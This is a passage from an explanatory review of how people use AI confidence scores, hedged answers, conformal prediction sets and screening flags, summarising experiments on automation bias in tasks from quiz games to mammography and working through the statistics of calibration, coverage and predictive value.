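The multiplication is valid only if the score is calibrated for cases like this one and her evidence is separate from the AI's. Suppose instead that she sees the 70% before reading the answer. She then looks for faults, and an ambiguous sentence strikes her as wrong. She assumes this impression is twice as likely if the answer is faulty, so she calculates 7:3 × 2:1 = 14:3, or 82%. But if the score produced the impression, she would have formed it just as often when reading sound answers with the same score. The likelihood ratio is then 1:1, and the correct figure is still 70%. She has counted the AI's opinion twice and lost the check that would have lowered the figure to 37%.

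A simpler rule applies when there are two options and the reviewer and the AI disagree. If their errors are unrelated and she can't tell which of her answers are more reliable than others, she should follow the AI whenever its confidence is higher than her own accuracy on similar cases. If the AI's confidence is 60%, a reviewer who is usually right 65% of the time should keep her answer, while one who is right 55% of the time should switch. To use the score, she therefore needs to know her own accuracy on that kind of case, which people often misjudge.

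Cohen and colleagues found that people consider their own confidence when deciding whether to adopt an AI's answer. In the visual-puzzle experiment, participants rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, and each additional point on the scale cut the odds of adopting a conflicting answer by about 42%. This is sensible if confident people are right more often. But only 48.8% of participants' final answers were right, although the researchers had told them that the AI had historically been right about 76% of the time. Many participants probably trusted their own answers too much.

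### Early experiments with displayed confidence

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from eight census attributes whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases with feedback, the workers answered 40 more, each time before seeing anything from the AI. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, and showed the AI's confidence to half of the workers.

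Workers who did not see the AI's confidence score switched to the AI's answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw the score switched much more often when it was above 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less often when it was below 60%. They understood the score and acted on it, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to cases that were hard for both the workers and the AI. Working alone, the workers were right 65% of the time on average and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate in every confidence band. Under the two-option rule, a worker with no special knowledge of a case should have followed the AI even when its confidence was low, so a warning about low confidence could not improve her answer. In the high bands, she and the AI seldom disagreed. The researchers tried to give some workers an advantage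 by withholding marital status, the most informative attribute, from the AI and telling those workers so. This made no difference to how often they switched. But with only nine people in each combination of conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

People contributed more in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), in which about 100 participants per condition judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law-school admission test questions. The researchers selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. When participants saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they were right on 89% of the beer reviews, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. Participants who saw this information also outperformed both the AI and unaided people on the other two tasks. Adding explanations produced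 no significant further gain, and on the beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's verdict made participants less accurate when the AI was wrong.

The experiment cannot show how much the confidence score contributed to this result, because every participant who received a verdict also saw the score. The result is still often read as support for showing confidence. The experiment does show two conditions that favour a gain. The score separated right from wrong verdicts well, since seven of the AI's eight errors on the 50 beer reviews fell in the less confident half. People also had knowledge that the AI lacked, since it got several beer reviews and law-school questions wrong that most people found easy.

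### Well-placed and badly placed hedges

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024) compared a language model's confident answers with hedged ones. Poelitz and colleagues report that the hedges made people less confident in the answers and less likely to accept them. Lower acceptance is desirable only if people mainly stop accepting wrong answers, which depends heavily on where the hedges appear.

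Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded exchanges from the puzzle task, up to the point where the AI had placed a piece, and asked whether they would accept the move. Participants could not see the piece. One group read the AI's original message, which often just repeated the instruction, and another read the same message with an accurate description of the chosen piece. Two more groups saw the description with added hedges. For one, the researchers used the answer key to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, they added a hedge wherever the model's stated beliefs were spread widely enough across the pieces, a rule a developer could use without knowing the answers.

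The table gives the acceptance rates, and the sensitivity (d′) and bias towards accepting (c) calculated from them. The calculation treats not accepting a move as rejecting it.

| Message | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| With description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Description and hedges on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 | 0.14 |
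| Description and hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Both kinds of hedge made participants more sceptical by almost the same amount. The hedges on known errors also improved discrimination, to about the level of a fifth group that could see the board. The hedges based on the model's own uncertainty made participants reject more moves of both kinds than the description alone did, and discrimination appeared to fall, although that difference could be chance.

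The model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors. Its hedges fell on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% on the 13 right moves, but only from 57% to 41% on the 29 wrong ones. Where the model was wrong but didn't hedge, acceptance rose from 56% to 62%. That rise may be noise, but a reader who has seen the AI express doubt elsewhere could naturally treat an unhedged answer as more reliable.

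A developer who looked only at the average acceptance rate might have concluded that hedging made people more careful. However, the participants judged recordings and were not affected by the result, so they could react differently in a real task.

### Shared difficulty and general distrust

The income and puzzle experiments failed for different reasons. In the income task, workers switched to the AI's answer more often when it was more confident, but they had no better answer of their own for the doubtful cases. Better knowledge would have helped them. In the puzzle task, people could reject many wrong moves when they had a precise description, but the model's hedges fell almost at random, so people needed a signal that better identified the wrong moves.

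Confidence scores can be useful even when the AI and its reviewers find the same cases hard. DeepMind's fact-checker was much more accurate than unaided raters on the full set of sentences, but on the 280 where it was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5% and theirs only to about 67%. A low score therefore correctly indicated where to prefer the human. To learn whether the AI's accuracy falls below the reviewers' as its confidence drops, a developer needs to test unaided reviewers at each confidence level.

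Scores are hardest to use when several AI systems produce them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with AI systems from different developers. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, then saw two AI systems' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team correctly said nitrogen. One AI system also said nitrogen, with 87% confidence, but the other made an arithmetic error and said carbon, with 93% confidence, so the team would have lost the points if it had followed the higher score.

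Across 1,440 such decisions, the teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%, and they replaced a right answer with an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time. They made little use of the scores. A researcher who studied video of the tournaments found that when teams revised their answers, they cited agreement between the AI systems in 54.8% of cases, their own knowledge in 35.0% and confidence in just 2.2%. Decisions based on confidence were right only 52.3% of the time. When a team and an AI disagreed, which is when the teams most needed the scores, choosing by the AI's confidence was also close to chance.

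Agreement between AI systems is also a confidence signal, like agreement among repeated samples, and it can mislead. When two AI systems gave teams the same right answer, the teams switched to it 82% of the time, compared with 45% when only one system was right and the other disagreed. If one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other's right answer in 64.5% of cases. If both gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right one more than 10% of the time. Because capable models increasingly make the same mistakes, a reviewer who treats their agreement as two independent opinions will sometimes be overconfident.

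### Better calibration, feedback and practice

An experiment by Nizri and colleagues suggests that calibrating confidence scores alone changes little. They showed 150 people rain forecasts for a planned outdoor activity, and another 175 people predictions of whether a borrower would repay a loan. Different groups saw the raw probabilities, calibrated ones or adjusted versions. Calibration reduced the average error in the stated probabilities from 8.9 percentage points for rain and 6.4 for loans to less than one in both tasks, yet people's decisions followed the calibrated forecasts about as closely as the raw ones. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly either. But the raw probabilities were already fairly accurate, so calibrating a severely overconfident system might have made a clearer difference.

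The adjustment that did have an effect came from prospect theory, which describes how people tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. Nizri and colleagues used a standard formula for the weight people give a stated probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, a value estimated for Americans, people treat a stated 90% as roughly 79%. An interface that reverses the formula therefore shows 90% when the calibrated probability is 79%. In both tasks, people's decisions followed these adjusted forecasts significantly more closely than the calibrated ones.

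Following the AI more closely does not necessarily improve a reviewer's judgments. Participants in the rain task had only the forecast to go on, so following it more closely was better. But a reviewer has her own evidence, and if she takes the displayed 90% literally, she would start from odds of 9:1 instead of about 4:1 and need much stronger evidence to overrule a wrong verdict. Vodrahalli and colleagues, cited by Nizri and colleagues, found that an AI that overstated its confidence could improve people's accuracy. That makes sense where people ignore too much good advice, but it is a poor reason to inflate the scores shown to a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's errors.

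Feedback has a stronger effect. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI was right about which colour had the most dots in a one-second animation. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. Participants learned after each judgment whether they had been correct. The AI was overconfident for one group, underconfident for another and well calibrated for a third. For a fourth, the scores were reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

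Between the first ten trials and the last ten, accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with the overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one. Participants accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong verdicts at first, but only 19% by the end. They had more trouble with the reversed scores. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of that group never learned to use the scores, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. People can evidently correct for a score that is consistently too high or too low, but many keep assuming that higher confidence means a better answer.

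These conditions were much easier than those of ordinary review. The scores separated right from wrong verdicts so well that an ideal observer could have been correct 97% of the time, whereas the scores in the puzzle task barely did better than chance. Feedback was immediate, and learning would probably be harder if it were delayed or absent. Because nobody could judge the dots independently, the best strategy was to rely entirely on the score. The experiment shows that people can learn to interpret an AI's confidence, but it leaves open whether they can do so while still giving proper weight to their own observations.

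The quiz players had to do both, and they improved. When the two AI systems disagreed, the rate at which teams chose the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. The teams hardly ever cited the confidence scores, so they probably learned which systems to trust on which subjects mostly by watching them succeed and fail.

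## Sets of possible answers

A prediction set contains few answers when the AI is confident and more when it is not, so its length shows the reviewer how uncertain the AI is. In one task from *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), people read the Reddit comment "You're right, it's relatable. Hope everything's OK for you" and chose which of ten emotions it expressed. The screen listed admiration, approval and optimism, with a 92% probability that the answer was one of the three. The correct answer was optimism. For a clearer comment, the screen might have listed only one.

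### Building a set with conformal prediction

A developer could simply list the AI's three likeliest answers every time, but the length would then carry no information. Conformal prediction varies the length from case to case and lets the developer choose in advance how often the list should contain the right answer, a rate known as coverage. It works with any model that scores the possible answers, and requires some past cases with known answers that the model did not see in training. The usual version has three steps:

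1. For each of n past cases, score how badly the model fitted the true answer. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that answer.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. Multiply n + 1 by the target coverage, round up, and use the score in that position as the cut-off.
3. For a new case, score every possible answer in the same way and list each one that scores no higher than the cut-off.

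Suppose nine past cases have scores of 0.04, 0.08, 0.11, 0.19, 0.25, 0.38, 0.52, 0.70 and 0.93, and the target is 80%. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, the cut-off is the eighth smallest score, 0.70, and the list includes every answer with a model probability of at least 30%. If the model gives a photograph of a skin condition 48% for psoriasis, 37% for eczema and 15% for melanoma, the list contains psoriasis and eczema. If it gives psoriasis 90%, the list contains only psoriasis.

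*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general argument for why the eighth score is the right cut-off. The true answer to the new case also has a score, though nobody knows it yet. If all ten cases come from the same source, that score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. If it is in the first eight ranks, it is no higher than the cut-off, so the list contains the right answer eight times out of ten. Nine cases are too few for a 95% target, because the cut-off would have to be the tenth score. The method would then have to list every possible answer.

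With this simple score, a very uncertain model can produce an empty list. If it gives four skin conditions a 25% probability each, none reaches the 30% threshold. Many developers therefore score each answer by adding up the probabilities of all the likelier answers, which gives longer lists for harder cases.

### What the guarantee covers

The 80% is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, each with new past cases and a new patient, not the probability that a particular list contains the right answer. Hullman and colleagues point out that this mistake appears even in published research, and the "92% probability" on Cresswell and colleagues' screen could lead users to make it too. Coverage also varies from one batch of past cases to another. With nine cases, it would typically differ from 80% by about 12 percentage points, and this gap shrinks with the square root of the number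 of cases.

The guarantee also does not apply to each subgroup. A system could reach 80% coverage overall by covering 90% of patients with common conditions (four-fifths of the total) and only 40% of those with rare ones. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) uses two simulated reviewers to show why this matters. One always recognises the right answer if it is on the list, so her accuracy on each condition equals the coverage for that condition. The other picks from the list at random, so longer lists also lower her accuracy. Neither can choose an answer that is not on the list. Developers can set a coverage target for each of several chosen groups, but this takes more data.

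The argument about ranks also fails if the cases change, for instance because a clinic buys a new camera. The new scores may then tend to be higher than the old ones, in which case the lists will omit the right answer more often than promised.

### A preregistered trial

Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 450 online participants, 50 for each combination of three tasks and three displays. Participants identified everyday objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, chose emotions for Reddit comments, or classified names in sentences from Wikipedia. For each task, one group saw no AI output, one always saw the AI's three most likely answers, and one saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list, so any advantage of the conformal sets had to come from their varying length or smaller average size, which ranged from 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

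On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with the lists of three, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the Reddit comments, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with the lists of three. People with conformal sets were also more accurate than unaided people on every task, while the lists of three made no significant difference on the photographs. Neither aid had a consistent effect on speed. Conformal sets made people significantly faster only at classifying names, and unaided people were the fastest at judging comments. The researchers deviated from their preregistration by replacing a dataset that contained many non-English sentences and using a simpler statistical test. Neither change is likely to explain a result that appeared on all three tasks.

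The benefit was largest when the conformal set contained a single answer. In those cases the display effectively recommended one answer, while the group with lists of three had two wrong answers to reject. Part of the gain therefore came from giving people a recommendation when the AI was confident, which does little to protect their independence. The AI alone was more accurate than any of the groups at judging comments and classifying names. People with conformal sets did better than both the AI and unaided people only on the photographs, where unaided people already outperformed the AI.

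Results also varied by type of object. People tended to do worse with the AI's help than without it on objects the AI often got wrong, such as bandages, batteries and blankets. Cresswell and colleagues warn that users could pick up a model's biases against some groups in the same way.

Participants could choose an answer outside the set. They did so on 5% of photographs, 8% of comments and 1% of names, close to the rates at which the researchers had told them the sets would be wrong. This match is consistent with well-judged reliance, but also with people leaving the set at random at those rates. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how often people left the set when it was wrong. The trial should have produced about 300 responses to photographs and 200 to comments for which the set omitted the right answer, but Cresswell and colleagues break accuracy down by set size and category rather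 than by whether the set was right.

### Long lists and degraded images

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) provides the closest evidence on missing answers. In the study, 600 people each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. They saw either no AI output, the AI's top answer, its ten most likely answers, or a conformal set with a 95% target. The top answer and the list of ten came with probabilities, but the conformal set didn't. Everyone could search for other labels. The researchers had added severe blur, frost or snow to 12 of each person's images, so these no longer resembled the images used to set the cut-off for including labels in the conformal set.

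On ordinary images that were hard for the AI, people using conformal sets were right 74.2% of the time when the sets averaged eight labels, but only 52.8% when they averaged about 51. When people chose a wrong label for an ordinary image, the set contained the right one 60% of the time. On the degraded images, the conformal sets still usually contained the right answer, but some became extremely large. The table shows the results for ten hard degraded images with especially large sets.

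| Display | Images for which the display included the right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | – | 52.2% |
| Top answer | 1 of 10 | 40.9% |
| Ten likeliest answers | 2 of 10 | 30.1% |
| Conformal set, averaging 91 answers | 9 of 10 | 51.1% |

The list of ten almost certainly reduced error detection. It omitted the right answer for eight of these ten images. Its users were right 30.1% of the time overall, so they were right on at most 38% of the eight (0.301/0.8), even if they were always wrong on the other two. Unaided people were right 52.2% of the time overall, so they were right on at least 40% of the eight ((0.522 − 0.2)/0.8), even if they were always right on the other two. If both groups were right half the time on the other two, the figures would be 25% and 53%. With so few images, the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

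People also did worse with the ten answers than with a single one, although both displays were usually wrong. Sixty percent of those who saw only the top answer explored the full hierarchy of labels for a better match, compared with fewer than 30% of those who saw a list. People may stop searching because ten plausible options look complete. A conformal set could have the same effect, but this experiment cannot show it, because the sets omitted the right answer for only four of the 80 images.

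### Forbidding answers outside the set

Some designs require the reviewer to choose from the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people, who sorted noisy images into 16 categories. One version offered only the answers in the set, and the other added an "Other" option that opened up the remaining categories. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the AI alone was right 84.8% of the time. At every competitive coverage level, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set.

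Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain this by counting two outcomes in the version with "Other". People answered wrongly when the set contained the right answer more often than they found the right answer when the set had omitted it. Some of those errors may have been wrong choices from within the set, which the restriction would not prevent. Still, people evidently went outside a set that contained the right answer often enough for the restriction to raise the average.

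When reviewers must choose from a set that omits the right answer, they have no way to report the error, so all of them get the case wrong, including those who can see that none of the options fits.

The cost depends on how many of the omitted answers people would have found alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, measure it as

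harm = cases where the unaided person is right and the set omits the right answer / all cases

If sets omit the right answer in 60 of 1,000 cases and unaided people get 25 of those 60 right, the harm is 2.5%. A developer can estimate this from unaided judgments before anyone uses the system, and then choose a cut-off that keeps the harm below a limit. The calculation assumes that removing wrong options from a set never leads a person who would have chosen correctly to choose wrongly. Nobody can test this directly, because the same person cannot judge the same case afresh both before and after the options are removed. A weaker assumption about averages can be tested, but it gives only a range for the harm, and the range is often wide.

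In experiments on noisy images, every setting caused some harm except the one that listed all the categories, and the settings with the highest average accuracy exceeded a 1% limit on harm. A persuasive single verdict creates the same conflict between average accuracy and error detection, but with sets of possible answers the designer can limit the harm in advance.

None of these experiments reports how well people detect errors when they are free to choose an answer outside the conformal set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez counted correct answers from outside the set but did not compare them with an unaided baseline. The participants were also ordinary people labelling everyday material. Straitouri and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ayush Jain and colleagues, in which a Google tool that lists possible skin conditions improved clinicians' diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. That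 figure does not show what happened when the right condition was missing from the list.

### Choosing between the members of a set

Hullman and colleagues argue that a conformal set gives a rational decision-maker too little to act on, because it does not show which member is more likely. In the skin example, the set of psoriasis and eczema would appear whether the model gave them probabilities of 65% and 32% or 35% and 34%. The set also left out melanoma, which the model gave a 15% chance. If that probability was calibrated, it would be reason enough to send the patient to a specialist.

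People who want to guard against the worst outcome can treat every answer in the set as possible and choose the action whose worst result is least bad. If the set includes melanoma, this would usually mean a referral. This rule suits treatment decisions better than labelling, because it gives no reason to prefer one label in the set over another if all wrong labels are equally bad.

People use sets in at least two ways. In the image-labelling experiment, about 23% of those who saw conformal sets reported forming their own judgment and then checking whether it was on the list, while about 39% said they looked at the AI's suggestions first and then assessed them. A reviewer who uses the list to narrow her options saves effort but may never consider an answer it omits, whereas one who judges first at least has her own answer to defend.

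Even a reviewer who judges first can give the set too much weight. Hullman and colleagues describe a plausible but mistaken way to update on a set with 95% coverage, in which the reviewer divides 95% of her belief among the answers in the set and 5% among the rest. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure of condition A, and the set contains only B and C. If A is the only condition left out, this rule cuts her belief in A to 5%. It would do the same if she had started at 50% or 99%, so her own examination no longer affects how likely she thinks A is.

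To update correctly, she needs to know how often the AI produces this set for each condition, and few reviewers will have those figures. Suppose it does so for 10% of patients with A and 60% of those with B or C, and that her evidence is separate from the AI's. The odds of A are then 0.9 × 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.6, or 3:2, so she should still think A is 60% likely.

Other designs start from the reviewer's own list. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a person proposes a set of answers and an algorithm then adds or removes some. The algorithm must, with high probability, keep the right answer if the person included it and add it if they did not. This protects what the person already knew, although someone still has to choose from the final set. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends the method to repeated exchanges. From the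 second round on, the AI's earlier sets can influence what the person proposes, so the algorithm may be protecting a judgment it helped to shape.

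## Flags and category labels cut from a score

Screening software usually calculates a continuous score for each case and compares it with one or more thresholds. The reviewer may see only the result, such as a flag on the case, a mark on the image or a category like "high risk".

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a commercial program that scores suspicious regions of a mammogram from 0 to 100. The highest score in a woman's four images becomes the score of the whole examination. The program marked every region that scored at least 10, and an examination counted as flagged if it scored at least 40. A reviewer who saw only the flag could not tell a score of 41 from one of 99, or a score of 39 from one of 0. Two of the mammograms reproduced in the paper scored exactly 40, and only one of the two women had cancer.

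A scale with several categories loses less information than a single flag, but similar scores on either side of a boundary still get different labels. Radiologists grade mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, where 1 and 2 are benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 are suspicious. The grade largely determines what happens next, so a small difference in a score near a boundary can decide whether software suggests a follow-up scan or a biopsy.

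### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Suppose a program reads 10,000 screening mammograms, 60 of them from women with cancer. It flags 90% of the cancers (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the healthy scans unflagged (its specificity).

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 54 | 994 | 1,048 |
| No flag | 6 | 8,946 | 8,952 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right, which here is 54/1,048, or 5.2%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged scans that are healthy, which here is 8,946/8,952, or 99.93%. The program classifies 90% of healthy scans and 90% of unhealthy scans correctly, but it produces about 18 false flags for every true one because healthy scans are so much more common.

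Calculating with odds gives the same result. A flag is nine times as likely on a scan with cancer as on a healthy one (90% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of cancer by nine, from 60:9,940 to 54:994. The absence of a flag divides the odds by nine, so the chance of cancer falls from 1 in 167 to 1 in 1,492.

A reviewer who treats every flag as a finding will recall 994 healthy women for further tests. Assuming that every unflagged scan is clear will cause her to miss six cancers, including any she would have found on her own. Because almost all unflagged scans are healthy, she could work this way for months before learning that she had missed a cancer.

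The 5.2% is also an average over scans with very different chances of cancer. Suppose 100 of the flagged scans have scores above 90 and contain 30 of the cancers. The chance of cancer is then 30% for those scans and about 2.5% for the other 948. A reviewer who sees only the flag, without the score, can't tell which group a scan belongs to.

Positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is, so it can be misleadingly high in an experiment that includes many cases. Half of the 758 women in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had cancer. The software alone flagged 276 examinations, and 261 of them were cancers, a positive predictive value of 95%. Its sensitivity was 69% and its specificity 96%. At the same sensitivity and specificity, only about one flag in ten would be right in a population where 60 women in 10,000 have cancer.

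*Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* reports how the software performed on chest X-rays from ordinary practice in the UK. It missed 34 (36.9%) of the cancers and flagged 943 (16.8%) of the patients without cancer. Those figures imply that about 6% of its flags were right. Some of its marks were on a rib or a pacemaker, and a radiologist would easily dismiss those. The radiologists' original reports had raised a false suspicion in only 2.0% of the patients without cancer.

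### Moving the threshold

A lower threshold catches more cancers and produces more false flags. If the scores of healthy and cancerous scans follow normal curves of equal width, the program in the example could run at any of these settings:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Cancers among unflagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
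| Low | 95% | 82% | 57 | 1,789 | 3.1% | 3 in 8,154 |
| Middle | 90% | 90% | 54 | 994 | 5.2% | 6 in 8,952 |
| High | 70% | 98% | 42 | 199 | 17.4% | 18 in 9,759 |

Raising the threshold from low to high removes almost nine-tenths of the false flags but leaves six times as many cancers unflagged. Reviewers should therefore give a flag more weight at the high setting and be less reassured when there isn't one. They can't make that adjustment if they don't know where the threshold is.

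The trade-off between sensitivity and reading workload differs between diseases. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* examined a system in which no specialist looks at the images that the software clears. A more cautious threshold recovered some of the lost sensitivity for diabetic retinopathy with little extra reading, but for age-related macular degeneration it recovered little and added much more work.

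### False marks and wrong categories

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on wrong categories. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with suggestions from a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent simulation, in which 20 radiology residents read written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each case came with an estimated risk of cancer as a percentage and a sentence interpreting it. Each estimate had a right and a wrong version, and each resident saw one version of each. The residents then chose a BI-RADS category and a course of action.

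The table gives the accuracy of the radiologists' categories and of the residents' chosen actions.

| Reviewers | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
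| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the error trials wrong, while the errors barely affected the advanced residents. The residents probably had the easier task, because their reports already described the findings in words and the wrong risk estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points. The radiologists had to find the abnormality themselves and choose the exact category.

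Early-stage residents did worst on the most serious errors, when the AI gave a malignant case too low a risk. They chose the right action 48% of the time in these cases, compared with 92% when the estimate was right. They were somewhat less confident in the AI's wrong estimates, with a median rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the right ones. Advanced residents' confidence fell from 5 for right estimates to 1 for wrong ones.

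Neither experiment measured over-reliance in the strict sense, because neither had an unassisted baseline.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. In the first session, the baseline, they worked alone. In the others, each image had a "Normal" or "Abnormal" label in the corner, supposedly from an AI, and the label was wrong on 12 cases. On the eight healthy patients labelled "Abnormal", the five radiologists in the analysis asked for an unnecessary scan 51.4% of the time without the label and 80.5% to 86.0% of the time with it.

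The pressure to follow a false flag may be partly legal. The rate of unnecessary follow-up was 86.0% when the radiologists expected the hospital's record to keep the AI's result, and 80.5% in the session where Bernstein and colleagues told them it would not (p = 0.03). The difference is modest, but the radiologists could not be sued for their decisions in the experiment.

A similar pattern appeared with marks on real patients' scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan once alone and once with commercial software, at least four weeks apart. When using the software, they looked at its marks first. The software placed at least one false mark on ten of the scans, usually on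 a harmless loop or branch of a vessel.

The three least experienced radiologists rated the falsely marked spots "certainly not" an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from 9 to 21 when they saw the marks. The three most experienced gave the "certainly not" rating in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions. The middle group's count fell from 18 to 14 with the marks, which could be chance. Experience protected these radiologists better than it protected those grading mammograms. One possible reason is that a mark shows the reader a specific spot to inspect, while a wrong category for the whole scan does not.

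The same marks also helped the inexperienced group read faster and find more of the real aneurysms (100%, up from 69%). For a dangerous condition, a hospital might reasonably accept the extra MRI scans. But two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, so false flags would still lead to some unnecessary follow-up even if no reader believed them.

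### Missing marks

The radiologists in the aneurysm study worried little about what the software might miss. Many assumed that its makers had tuned it to catch nearly everything. If readers assume this of software with a high threshold, they will treat the absence of a mark as stronger evidence than it is.

Bernstein and colleagues had radiologists read X-rays from four patients with lung cancer, with and without the wrong label "Normal". Working alone, the radiologists failed to request follow-up 2.7% of the time. With the wrong label, they failed 20.7% to 33.0% of the time. The 20.7% came from the session in which the AI drew a box around anything it classified as abnormal. These four images had no boxes, so Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images left the radiologists more effort for unmarked ones. However, that session always came last, so practice could explain the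 difference, and each figure rests on only 20 readings.

Bernstein and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Alberdi and colleagues of computer-aided detection, the older software that marked mammograms. When the software failed to mark a cancer, 21% of readers using it reported the cancer, compared with 46% of a separate group without it.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the UK health service's breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without software and again six weeks later with software that marked any region scoring at least 10. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases in the second round, which suggests the readers searched them less thoroughly.

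On 14 healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, the opposite of the effect false marks had in the aneurysm study. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on the study, describes a healthy mammogram with three marks, scored 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did with the software. The low scores may have reassured them, but the readers always used the software in the second round, so seeing the cases again may also have helped.

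Taib and colleagues conclude that developers should set thresholds to avoid missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. A simple calculation supports this. If readers' sensitivity falls from 71% to 39% on cancers that the software leaves unmarked, the effect on overall sensitivity depends on how many cancers it marks. Overall sensitivity falls by 0.10 × 32 = 3.2 percentage points when the software marks 90% of cancers, and by 9.6 points when it marks 70%. The calculation treats medians from a small test set as general rates and assumes that readers react to a missing mark the same way at every threshold, although they might become more complacent with software that rarely misses anything. Marks also take time to check. AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

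Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used a high threshold of 40 so that the software's specificity would match that of the average radiologist in ordinary screening. Pairs of radiologists read the 758 mammograms without the software and again six weeks later with it. They settled doubtful cases by discussion, as Swedish screening requires.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
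| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Both of the radiologists' figures moved towards the software's. With the software, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed. Almost all the individual changes were from suspicious to clear. The first reader made 66 of these and only two the other way, and the second made 102 and four. Most of the switches to clear were right, but the first reader dismissed a real cancer in 25 of them and the second in 32. These mistakes were more common when the signs were subtle, such as a slight asymmetry, and the readers rarely dismissed a finding that they had rated highly suspicious.

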